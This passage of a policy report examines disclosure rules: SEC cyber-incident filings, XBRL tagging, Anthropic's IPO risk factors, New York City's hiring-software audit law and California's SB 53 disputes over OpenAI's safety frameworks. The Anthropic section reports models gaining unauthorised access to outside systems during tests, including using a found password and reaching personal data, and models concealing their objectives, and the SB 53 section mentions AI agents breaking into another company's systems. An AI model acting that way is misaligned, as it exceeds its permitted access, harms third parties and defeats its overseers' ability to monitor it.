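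The four days run from the company's decision that an attack is material, not from the attack or its discovery. A company that finds an intruder on Monday 2 March and decides on Monday 23 March that the attack is material has until Friday 27 March to file, 25 days after the discovery. If it decides that the attack is immaterial, it never has to file. The rule requires companies to decide "without unreasonable delay", but an outsider would need to know what managers had learned and when to prove a violation. By contrast, a drug trial's deadline runs from a date on a public register.

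A deadline that ran from discovery would produce many alarming and useless notices, because on the first day a company often cannot tell whether an intruder copied one file or a million. Even with the later start, companies file before they have all the facts. River Financial reported an attack under Item 1.05 in June 2026 and then amended its report three times, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a seller of filings data.

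Many companies have disclosed attacks without using Item 1.05. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends*, a law firm's review from February 2025, counted 41 companies that had reported incidents on Form 8-K since April 2024. Of these, 15 used Item 1.05 and 26 used Item 8.01, a voluntary heading for "other events" with no deadline and no required contents. The rent-to-own company Upbound also used Item 8.01 in 2026, calling its incidents "not material" on current facts and promising to reassess. SEC staff had asked companies in May 2024 to keep Item 1.05 for material attacks, so the choice of heading is not evidence of evasion. The filings in the review had become more detailed about affected systems and stolen data, especially those under Item 1.05.

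None of this evidence shows how well companies comply. The disclosure requirement covers every material attack on a listed company, but nobody has a complete list of those attacks, so fifteen filings could account for most of them or a small fraction.

Criminals can evidently use a disclosure duty as an extra threat when they demand a ransom. In November 2023, weeks before the SEC's disclosure rule took effect, the ransomware group AlphV complained to the agency that its victim, the software company MeridianLink, had not disclosed the attack.

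The SEC's enforcement has weakened since then. Its most prominent case was against SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to break into customers' networks. A judge threw out most of the claims in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest on 20 November 2025, as *SEC cybersecurity disclosure rules 2026 update* reports. The case concerned statements made before Item 1.05 existed, so it did not test that rule.

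The rule has powerful opponents. According to LexBlog, the two Republican commissioners opposed it when it was adopted, and Republican appointees have since gained a majority under a new chair, Paul Atkins. Banking associations petitioned for the rule's repeal in May 2025. In April 2026 five financial trade associations asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 and the annual report on cybersecurity management, or to narrow them and protect companies from liability for forecasts (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). In their letter, SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), they requested the same changes for foreign companies listed in the United States. Companies were still filing under Item 1.05 that summer, but the SEC has been cutting other requirements. In November it proposed to reduce what companies disclose about executive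 pay, according to Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*.

### Risk warnings and machine-readable accounts

In the "risk factors" section of its annual report, a company describes in prose what could go wrong. The report also contains financial statements, which the company must file in XBRL as well, a format that attaches a standard electronic tag to each number.

Risk factors tend to be long and vague, partly because a 1995 law protects a company's forecasts from lawsuits if they come with "meaningful cautionary statements". Each added warning gives the company a little more protection and has almost no downside. *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found that the typical annual report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013, and became more repetitive and less specific. Risk factors were among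 the few topics that accounted for most of the growth. They still carry some information, as John Campbell and colleagues found in 2014 that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them and that investors responded.

At worst, risk disclosures describe something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In October 2024 the technology company Unisys paid a $4 million penalty after the SEC found that it had described cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk even though it knew hackers had already stolen its data twice. Readers of its annual report could not tell whether Unisys had ever been attacked.

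A program can collect the same item from thousands of companies if their accounts are tagged. If each company tags its sales as "Revenues" and gives the period and currency, an analyst can rank the companies by sales in seconds. The program can also check whether the parts add up to the total, but this check isn't possible for a paragraph about risk.

*Does It Add Up?* (Debreceny and colleagues, 2010) checked the first round of XBRL filings, which came from the largest companies, and found errors in about a quarter of them. Many came from entering a number with the wrong sign. A 2013 study by Hui Du and colleagues found that errors became less frequent as companies gained experience. A reader can detect such mistakes from the filing alone.

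Comparability was a harder problem because companies may invent a tag when no standard one fits. If one company tags an expense as "CloudHostingCosts" and its rival uses the standard tag for cost of services, a program will treat the two expenses as different. *Flex or Break?* (Debreceny et al., 2011) found that 40% of the invented tags were unnecessary because the standard list already had an equivalent. A structured form therefore needs someone to maintain the list of fields and discourage filers from adding their own.

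Tags also help much less with text than with numbers. The 2023 rule requires companies to tag their cyberattack reports, but a tag on a descriptive passage usually marks a whole block of text. A program can find the paragraph on an attack's impact in every filing but may not be able to tell which attack was worse. A correctly tagged figure can also be false, as can the figures in a fully completed pollution form.

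### Anthropic's filing to go public

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. The SEC declared the registration statement effective on 18 November, and Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The SEC's declaration did not endorse the statement's contents, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

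The risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing run to 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026). Some passages are too general to be proved wrong, such as the warning that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" about catastrophic or existential risks (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has been more specific in public, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

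Other passages are concrete. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and accessed an individual's personal information. Anthropic also told investors that its ability to measure whether its models behave as intended "may decline", because the models are getting better at concealing their objectives.

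Mills calls the filing unusually candid. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who reads AI developers' safety reports closely, thinks the filing is mostly boilerplate and plays down the danger "quite a lot". The filing has no standard measure of risk, so readers can't settle the disagreement by comparing it with another developer's filing.

Securities law does give Anthropic a strong reason to avoid false statements. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a material error in the registration statement, or the omission of a required fact, without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. Directors and the banks that sold the shares are liable too, unless they investigated with reasonable care, so they had a financial reason to question the text. The 1995 protection for forecasts does not apply to a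 company's first public offering. If Anthropic had warned only that its models "could" break into other systems, when four of them already had, it would have risked the same accusation as Unisys.

Now that the shares trade publicly, Rule 10b-5 can also apply to a system card. If a card reported that a model passed a test for helping with biological weapons when it had failed, investors who lost money when the truth came out could argue that the statement had misled them. They would have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that the falsehood caused their loss. If the card didn't mention the test, *Macquarie* would probably protect the company from such a suit, unless the omission made something else in the card misleading. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on vague promises, so a statement like "we take safety seriously" carries little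 legal risk.

Section 404 covers controls over financial reporting, so Anthropic's auditor will not examine whether its researchers ran a safety evaluation properly. Item 1.05 would probably apply if hackers stole a valuable model from Anthropic. It covers attacks that endanger the reporting company's own systems or data, so it would seem not to apply if Anthropic's model broke into someone else's network.

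The materiality standard leaves the widest gap in scope, because it depends on what matters to investors. If a flaw in a model did $2 billion of damage to third parties, and a developer worth $500 billion expected to pay $50 million of it, the payment would be 0.01% of the company's value, and a reasonable investor might not care. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus covers harms only as they affect Anthropic, and he proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on how they affect everyone else. He also notes Anthropic's warning to investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Rice and colleagues found that admitting a control weakness raised a company's chance of being penalised, so the worry is realistic, and it could make a listed developer more guarded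 in its system cards. A public risk statement would face the same pressure, and people harmed by a false one would have no claim under securities law unless they had also bought or sold the shares. To protect them, a law has to define a material fact by its effect on the public, as California's SB 53 does when it prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

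## New York City's bias-audit law for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is a disclosure law written for job applicants rather than investors. It requires employers that screen applicants with certain kinds of software to publish figures on how the software treats men, women and different racial groups. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. Each employer decides whether its software is covered, so outsiders don't know how many employers should have published figures.

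### What the law requires

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools". The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines these as tools that use machine learning or similar methods to produce a simple output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation to interview someone. The employer must also use that output in one of three ways:

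- It relies on the output alone.
- It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- It uses the output to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

The law can cover a tool that only sorts CVs at the first stage, but it exempts one that searches a database for people who have not applied, according to the department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

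An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website, with the source of the data, the results for each group and the date it began using the tool. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to ask for an alternative, but the employer does not have to provide one.

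The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the employer or the software vendor, but one of them still chooses the auditor, just as Gujarat's factories chose theirs. The city's schedule sets penalties of $375 to $1,500 per violation, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023), and these can add up daily.

### Calculating an impact ratio

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which compares each group with the group that did best:

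impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group.

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the software selects 60 of the men and 30 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or 0.67. If a tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the overall median. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women.

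American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.67 every year and keep using the tool without violating this law, though the employer might be violating laws against discrimination.

The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The department's rule includes a sample audit of about 2,600 applicants, in which the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American and Alaska Native women. An auditor could omit that ratio because the group has only 17 women. The exemption has a sensible purpose, since one selection can greatly change a small group's ratio. If the tool had selected eight of these women instead of seven, their ratio would have been 0.90. The summary must still give the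 group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the missing ratio.

Employers that use the same tool may share one audit, as long as each has contributed data or is using the tool for the first time, but pooling their data can hide further disparities. Suppose one employer screens 900 men and 900 women and selects half of each. Another screens 100 of each and selects 40 men and 20 women. The second employer's ratio is 0.5, but the pooled ratio is 0.96. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's sample audit for appearing to merge data in this way, and recommends separate ratios for each position.

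### The search for audits at 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports a study in which 155 Cornell University students, acting as job seekers, looked for the required documents in the autumn of 2023. The researchers took a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up mostly of those that had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

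The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The students could not see notices that employers sent only to people who had applied. Their sample was built around Cornell graduates, so it contained few employers of workers such as warehouse staff.

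Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing document, some of them legal, so they do not conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law.

| Why a document might be missing | Would this break the law? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it is wrong |
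| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool |
| It has an audit but has chosen not to post it | Yes, if it uses a covered tool |
| It sends its notices by email or post | No, though it must still post the audit summary |
| It posted the document somewhere hard to find | Probably, because the summary must be "clear and conspicuous" |

The researchers use "null compliance" to describe this situation, in which an outsider can confirm that an employer has complied but cannot establish that it hasn't. Outsiders don't know which employers the law covers (the "covered set", in the terms used for drug trials and factories). Researchers who studied American drug trials before 2017 also had to guess which trials the law covered, but they had a register of trials to work from.

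### How employers decide that a tool is not covered

Whether the law covers a tool depends on how much weight an employer gives its score relative to other criteria. Suppose two companies buy the same scoring software. The first bases its decision 40% on the score, 30% on an interview and 30% on experience, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score 33%, the interview 34% and experience 33%, so it doesn't need one. An applicant couldn't tell the two companies apart, and the second could have chosen its weights to avoid the audit. Many employers have no written weights, so even an honest one would find the test hard to apply.

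Of the 26 employers that completed the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some may have been right. One employer had posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered. Others told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools. That alone does not exempt them, because the law can cover a tool that counts for more than any other factor.

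At least one employer had stopped using hiring software for New York jobs to comply with the law. It is unclear whether this helped or hurt applicants, because nobody publishes impact ratios for the managers who read CVs instead.

### What the published audits left out

The audits that Wright and colleagues found contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine of them were below 0.8. Audit firms had told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below 0.8 for some group, though the tools in the audits Wright and colleagues found may have been fair. Several firms also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Before the search began, one employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8. It did not reply when the researchers asked about the report, and it may have stopped using the tool.

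For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours gathering every audit they could find up to November 2024. Of the 116 they found, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. The earlier study found only 9 of 386 ratios below that level, but the two results are more consistent than they seem because a full audit can contain 23 ratios. If each ratio independently had the same chance of being below 0.8 as in the earlier study, about 40% of full audits would contain at least one. So some employers do publish poor results, though the collection still can't show how many others withheld theirs.

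Many of the audits were also incomplete or wrong. The law requires the date when the employer began using the tool, but the researchers could not find it in 86% of the audits. More than half contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's formula because every group is compared with the most successful one. Some used artificial test data, which the rule allows when there are too few real applicants. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random, so the audit could not show whether the tool was biased.

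Missing information about applicants is a bigger problem, and employers are less to blame for it. Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and the city forbids auditors to guess. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's ratio is 0.8, and there are 25 more applicants of unknown sex. If all 25 were women, the ratio would be 0.64 if the tool rejected them all and 1.04 if it selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure would be 28%.

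### The comptroller's audit of enforcement

A December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, concluded that the city's first two years of enforcement were "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department relied mainly on complaints and received almost none. An IT company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, puts the total at two in two years. This was partly because complaints got lost. When the comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline posing as complainants, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

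A better helpline would not solve the whole problem, because employers that ignore the law are the least likely to attract complaints. The department asks people who complain to give the tool's name and type, but applicants to these employers receive no notice and may not know that a tool was used.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how companies posted the results. These violations are unproven, but greater strictness alone can't explain so large a difference. The department's staff had not followed their own investigation workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help.

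The choice of companies was another weakness. The department took all 32 from lists of companies with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. A review of those companies, however thorough, could not have found an employer that published nothing.

In its response, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak, because an agency that relies on complaints and receives only two has little evidence about compliance either way. The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly, use the technology office's expertise and check that audits are up to date. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that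 nobody had complained about.

Sources disagree about whether the department can investigate proactively. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to do so. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, wrote that the comptroller found it could but rarely did. The department's 32 reviews suggest that it can at least examine companies' published material without waiting for a complaint.

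### Changes in 2026

The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the city's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has given the department more money and staff, and that it now has a research and analytics division for complex investigations. Levine has named algorithmic decisions as a priority, along with pricing and subscriptions, and in the autumn he set out a strategy that stressed enforcing existing laws (The Chief, *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*).

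These changes have yet to produce much visible action on hiring software. In August, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still described enforcement as quiet, though it warned employers not to take that as a sign of safety. The definition of a covered tool has not changed since 2023. In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the city council ordered a study of how automated tools affect employees.

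Since January, Illinois has required employers to tell employees when they use AI in employment decisions, but the state has postponed the detailed rules. From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to disclose the AI tool's trade name and data sources, which would help an applicant make a complaint, but it will not require a bias audit.

### The employers' side

Employers had good reason to find the law confusing. Ray, Sislak and Freedberg report in *NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Guidance on AI Regulations* that the city revised its rules repeatedly, delayed enforcement and published its guidance two business days before enforcement began. DLA Piper, which advises employers, calls the decision about whether a tool is covered "highly fact-specific". Most employers also rent their software from vendors, which hold much of the data an auditor needs but have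 no duties under the law.

The more serious objection is that an honest report can be used against the employer that publishes it. A rejected applicant's lawyer can start building a case from an impact ratio below 0.8, even though the ratio does not prove discrimination, since the tool might be measuring a skill the job requires. The law does not protect employers against this. An employer whose managers choose by instinct may discriminate more but has no audit results to publish.

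Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for a year's violation at $547,500, or $1,500 a day. If an employer thought it had a 1% chance of paying that, the expected cost would be $5,475, far less than the cost of defending even a weak discrimination suit. In the deterrence condition, *S* includes the lawsuits an employer avoids by not disclosing, as it did for listed companies with weak financial controls.

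The federal part of this risk may have shrunk. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo in June 2026 argued against enforcing discrimination law based on unequal outcomes alone. But private suits over hiring software continue, and state and city discrimination laws still apply.

One answer would be a safe harbour, a rule that stops courts or regulators from using a published audit against the employer. More employers would probably then publish poor ratios, but applicants rejected by a biased tool would lose some of the best evidence for their case.

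## California's SB 53 in its first year

New York City's consumer department did not know which employers were using hiring software. California can more easily identify the companies covered by SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, because few companies can afford to train the models it covers, and most of them are well known. But the law lets each large company write the safety policy it must follow, so the main allegations of 2026 have depended on what the wording of OpenAI's policy required.

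### Who must report

The law applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts later refinement as well as the original training. If a developer uses 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model and another 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> to refine it, the total is 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so the law covers the refined model even though the original was below the threshold.

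Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that uses investors' money to fund a huge training run has lighter duties until its revenue exceeds that threshold.

Developers do not have to register their models or publish how much computing power they used. If a lesser-known company releases a model without a report, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it broke the law or stayed below the threshold. The law directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to aim for definitions that outsiders can verify.

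### The framework and the transparency report

A large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

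The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors and its security for unreleased models. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these subjects. A company could cover its use of outside assessors by writing that it consults them when it thinks they would help. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

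Developers must also publish a transparency report no later than the day they release a new model or a substantially modified one.

| Required item | Who must report it |
|---|---|
| Developer's website and a way to contact it | All frontier developers |
| Release date | All frontier developers |
| Languages and types of output | All frontier developers |
| Intended uses and general restrictions on use | All frontier developers |
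| Summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments made under the framework | Large developers only |
| Summary of the results | Large developers only |
| Summary of how far third-party evaluators were involved | Large developers only |
| Summary of other steps taken to fulfil the framework | Large developers only |

A reader can check most of the first four items by visiting the website and trying the model. The last four contain the safety information, which the developer summarises in its own words. The law does not specify how long a summary must be or which tests it must mention. To penalise a developer for leaving out bad results, the state would have to argue that what remained was misleading or no longer a fair summary.

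A system card counts as a transparency report if it contains the required information. This spares companies from writing the same information twice, but the required items can be scattered through a card of several hundred pages. The legislature declared in its findings that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting by frontier developers is required". The law made the reporting mandatory but did not create a structured form. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged in its analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that the bill prescribed no particular standards for the disclosures.

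### What developers may keep private

A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could therefore compare the two versions later.

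A developer must publish a report when it makes a model available to a third party, unless the third party's main purpose is to help develop or evaluate the model. For internal use, a large developer instead sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office must restrict access to these summaries, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

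A duty to summarise "any assessment" gives a company a reason to assess less. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn of this incentive where the law sets no minimum requirements for an assessment. SB 53 partly guards against it by requiring a company to describe in its framework how it assesses the risks of internal use. How well this works depends on how specific the company made that description.

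### False statements and penalties

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. A large developer must also not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. The ban could apply to a blog post or an interview, because it is not limited to formal reports.

SB 53 makes an exception for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. If a company states that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, and the careful tests behind that statement later turn out to be flawed, the exception would probably protect the company. It would be much less likely to apply if the company's own scientists had warned beforehand that the tests did not work.

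A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a missing or non-compliant document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a failure to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a customer or campaign group that spots a gap has to persuade the state to act. A smaller frontier developer must still publish a basic report, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

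A company at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue. In the deterrence condition, *F* is therefore small compared with *S*, which could be weeks of sales if an honest report delayed a release. The fine alone is unlikely to deter the largest developers, though damage to their reputation might.

The law does more to raise the chance of detection (*p*). It bars a developer from punishing employees who work on the risk of serious incidents if they tell the attorney general that the developer has violated the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. These employees can know that a developer left a test out of a system card, which no reader of the card could detect.

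### What lawmakers removed

SB 53 is a reduced version of earlier proposals. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required annual third-party audits and a way to shut models down, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Wiener then wrote SB 53, and lawmakers narrowed that too. The committee's analysis lists the changes, which it says were meant to address opponents' concerns. The most important for disclosure were these:

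| Subject | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Compulsory from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue threshold for a large developer | $100 million | $500 million |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Serious incidents | Some categories did not depend on actual harm | Those categories require actual harm |
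| Power to change which developers the law covers | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |

Lawmakers also added the good-faith exception and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Anthropic supported the bill, while several industry groups opposed it or asked for further changes. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI lobbied against it.

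Removing the audits made no difference in 2026, since they would not have started for another four years. The narrower definition of a serious incident probably did matter, because it left out events in which a company lost control of a model but nobody was hurt.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of a violation came in February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports both the accusation and OpenAI's response.

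The argument concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for rating how dangerous its models are. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk, meaning it could make serious cyberattacks easier. According to the Midas Project, that rating required special safeguards against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

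OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the policy. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. OpenAI accepted that the policy's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card it published with the model.

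Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the potential violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it does not violate the plan or lie about it.

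OpenAI relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement to conclude that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and it has said it has no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI therefore could not show that the model lacked it, especially since a less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. These points make OpenAI's conclusion less certain but do not prove it wrong.

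An honest misreading might not excuse OpenAI if the Midas Project is right about the wording. The good-faith exception covers only statements, and failing to comply with a framework is a separate violation. Good faith could still reduce the penalty, and a court might accept OpenAI's reading of its own policy. The court would also have to decide whether the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legal framework at the time, because the company did not publish a separate document for SB 53 until May. If it was not, OpenAI would need to point to another published policy that met the duty in February.

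The clarification raises another problem, because a commitment has little force if a company can narrow it in the system card for the model that would otherwise breach it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Under SB 53, a material change belongs in a revised framework, not only in a system card. The dispute is over whether OpenAI's clarification changed the policy or only explained it.

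The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and neither it nor a court has publicly decided who was right.

### The missing risk tiers

In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for SB 53. The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. For some of these, it sets out three tiers of increasing danger.

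In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month. The Midas Project was most concerned about the lack of a risk assessment for loss of control, because agents running on OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems that summer.

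OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53 and that it shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It added that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements. But the newer document also states that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" under the California law, so OpenAI has to follow that document.

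Some of its wording supports OpenAI. The company promises to use tiers to estimate risks only "where appropriate and practicable". It describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory and sets out no tiers for it, so there was no reason to expect any card to give one. OpenAI does set out three tiers for loss of control, but it labels these exploratory too, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

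Other passages support the Midas Project. OpenAI writes that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, as well as from cyberattacks and weapons. It also writes, without the qualifier "where practicable", that it reviews the tiers for each kind of risk when deciding whether the remaining danger is acceptable. If OpenAI followed this procedure, its staff must have considered the tiers for GPT-6 Astra before the release.

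OpenAI's framework does not require system cards to state a tier, so omitting one is not in itself a violation. OpenAI documents its results in a "Safety and Security Model Report", which it treats as its transparency report under SB 53, and also publishes details in system cards or elsewhere. But SB 53 requires developers to publish the transparency report on their websites, so a private model report would not be enough. If the system card serves as the public report, it must summarise the assessments OpenAI made under its framework and give their results.

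The card for GPT-6 Astra may come close to this on cyberattacks. OpenAI rated the model "critical", the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, for its ability to carry out advanced attacks autonomously. The Frontier Governance Framework describes its top cyber tier in very similar terms, so a reader gets most of the information without the tier's label.

The case against OpenAI is stronger on loss of control. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no assessment for this risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning to that section that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The section provides useful evidence about loss of control, but it omits how serious OpenAI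 judged the risk to be and whether the model had reached a threshold.

The attorney general could settle much of this by asking OpenAI for the tier assessments it made before each release. If they exist and OpenAI published no summary of them anywhere, the company probably did not meet the transparency requirement. If they don't exist, OpenAI would have to argue that making them was not "appropriate and practicable". That argument would be hard to make for cyberattacks and easier for loss of control.

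### Keeping legal and voluntary policies apart

Anthropic also has two policies. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers good practice. OpenAI separated its policies later, and the separation is less clear because its Frontier Governance Framework states that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices".

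There are good reasons to keep a voluntary policy separate from the legal document. The policy can address dangers the law does not cover, use different definitions and change as the science does. If every ambitious promise became legally binding, cautious lawyers would remove many of them. A separate legal document also shows the public which commitments the state can enforce.

SB 53 penalises companies for breaking their written promises but doesn't require them to promise much. Suppose one company commits to having outsiders test every model and then leaves one out, while another commits to using outside testers "where appropriate" and uses none. The first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although the first did far more testing. Companies will learn from this to write vaguely, as listed companies do in their risk factors.

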